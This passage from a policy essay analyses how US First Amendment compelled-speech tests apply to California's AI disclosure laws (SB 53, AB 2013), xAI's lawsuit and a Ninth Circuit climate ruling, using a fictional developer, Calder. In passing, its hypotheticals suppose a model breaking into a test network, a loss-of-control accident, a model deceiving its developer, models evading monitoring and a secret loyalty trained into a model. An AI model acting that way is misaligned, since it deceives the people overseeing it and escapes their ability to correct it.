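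Open research would let outsiders look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. They could inspect a company's work to check whether the company was following a rule, and competitors' researchers, who know the subject best, could object if it was not. It would also be much harder for a company to train a secret loyalty into a model.

The writer accepts that companies would lose most of their valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. A more limited system based on outside auditors is therefore more likely. Plan A also pairs openness with an agreement to restrain the development that everyone can see, which is one way out of the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. If California ordered the same openness on its own, it would give its developers' methods to competitors that it cannot regulate.

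The argument is stronger for research on making models behave well. Such research rarely helps an attacker, and a rival that copies a good method makes its own models safer. A company may still want to keep a method secret if it also improves the product, but the public has a strong interest in every developer having it.

### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to censor them. A duty to publish a safety report therefore raises a First Amendment question, while an order to install a shutdown switch usually doesn't, because it regulates what a developer does. SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have, but its central duties are more open to a First Amendment challenge.

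Courts apply one of three tests to such duties, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain:

- The *Zauderer* test is the easiest for a state to pass. It comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. A state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.
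- The *Central Hudson* test, or intermediate scrutiny, is harder. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.
- Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely pass.

The first two tests apply only to commercial speech, which the Supreme Court has described as speech that proposes a commercial transaction, such as an advertisement. Courts disagree about what else counts. They also disagree about when a factual disclosure qualifies for the *Zauderer* test, and some judges would limit it to disclosures that correct deceptive advertising.

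Until recently, when businesses objected to factual disclosure requirements, courts usually applied *Zauderer* and ruled against them. This began to change in 2018 with *NIFLA v. Becerra*. California had required pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to display notices that included information about the state's services. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

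In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated content. The court suggested that the state could make companies publish their existing policies, but it applied strict scrutiny because the law also made them address hate speech, misinformation and other subjects the state had chosen. The court also blocked another California law, which required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, because companies would have had to give opinions about what was harmful.

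Scientific disagreement can make a required warning controversial even when the subject isn't political. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in pockets. But courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. These later rulings suggest that any law requiring developers to warn of an AI catastrophe would be vulnerable, since experts disagree even more widely about that risk.

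### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued to block AB 2013 as the law took effect. It argues that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds its models, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets would take its property in breach of the Constitution.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone who wants reliable medical answers, for example, might look for a model trained on medical data. Bernal saw nothing in the law intended to influence the views a model expresses.

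But Bernal applied *Central Hudson*, not *Zauderer*, although he was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial. He noted that the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once both sides had produced more evidence, for instance if it could show that summaries this general do little for consumers. A vague summary may therefore be too useless to justify California's law, while a detailed one may reveal trade secrets.

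The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. By 28 November the court had not published a decision, and AB 2013 remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law for now, so even a win for California would leave the constitutional question open.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the ruling could undo disclosure laws well beyond those on training data. That fear is reasonable for California, but the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois. A ruling that AB 2013 is too vague would also threaten other disclosure laws far less than a ruling that technical facts about a model are not commercial speech.

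### A climate ruling that separates facts from predictions

The Ninth Circuit gave a strong hint of its approach nine days before it heard xAI. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, business groups challenged two California climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

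A divided Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court treated these figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. It applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* would also apply. It credited studies finding that mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

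The court reached the opposite result on emissions by suppliers and customers because those figures concern other companies' conduct. It also found that all of SB 261 is probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law made companies predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and lawsuits, and judge how climate change should affect their business plans. The court saw these as subjective judgements on a politically contested topic.

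It then named less restrictive ways for California to reach its goals, including encouraging voluntary disclosure and regulating emissions directly. A company that wins such a case could therefore end up under a stricter law, because the state may have to order it to pollute less instead of requiring it to report on the risks.

The ruling is preliminary, and further appeals are possible. A lower court must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the part on suppliers and customers. If it cannot, companies may no longer have to report even their own emissions.

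### Three SB 53 duties under these tests

Suppose Calder, the fictional developer, objects to three statements that SB 53 requires it to write: a test result, a risk assessment and an accident report.

#### A test result

Calder's transparency report states that its model broke into a test network in 12 of 40 attempts. Like an emissions figure, this is a past measurement of the company's own work. A bank could use it when deciding whether to buy access to the model, and an investor could use it to judge the risk of lawsuits. A court would probably treat the figure as commercial speech and apply either *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*.

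The connection to a sale is weaker if customers care little about harm to strangers. But emissions also harm strangers, and the Ninth Circuit accepted reducing emissions as a substantial interest after finding that emissions figures mattered to investors.

California would find it harder to prove that the duty makes people safer. Nobody has yet shown that SB 53 changes developers' precautions, so the state has no equivalent of the emissions studies. It could rely more on its interest in informing customers and investors, but better research on the law's effects would also help the state defend the law in court.

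A stricter law might be easier to defend. If California ordered every large developer to run the same test, the order would regulate conduct, and the published result would be a standard measurement, like tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted.

#### A risk assessment

Calder must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk. Suppose it concludes that its safeguards keep the chance of a mass-casualty attack acceptably low. That conclusion is partly a prediction and partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so it resembles the reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected in the climate and child-safety cases. It is the most likely of the three statements to face strict scrutiny.

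California could reply that SB 261 made companies speculate about politics, litigation and their reputations, while SB 53 concerns the developer's own product. Calder sets its own thresholds, chooses its methods, and does not have to agree that the risk is serious. But the state defines which catastrophes count, so a developer that considers loss of control a fantasy could object that it must describe its product in terms it rejects.

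Under strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, but the law might still not be narrow enough. Calder could suggest alternatives such as voluntary reports, confidential reports to officials, or direct safety standards.

California could instead make Calder publish the facts behind its conclusion: the tests it ran, the results, the threshold in its framework and the safeguards it added. This would follow Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice that legislators ask for facts about products rather than make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed subject. It would also fit the hint in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that a state may require publication of existing policies. But outsiders would lose Calder's explanation of why it thought those safeguards were enough, and an expert would often find a mistake there.

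#### An incident report

After the accident in Rotterdam, Calder must tell California when it happened and briefly describe it. The report gives facts about a past event involving Calder's own model to officials who need them to respond. The state has a strong interest in learning of a dangerous loss of control, and a short confidential report is a modest way to serve it. This is probably the safest of the three duties, although a report to an official is still compelled speech, and its confidentiality weakens any argument that it helps customers choose a product.

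The report must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. This is simple for an injury. But if a model deceived its developer without hurting anyone, the developer has to judge whether the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. California could avoid most of this problem by requiring developers to report every case in which a model disables or evades monitoring outside a test, and letting the state's experts judge how serious each case was.
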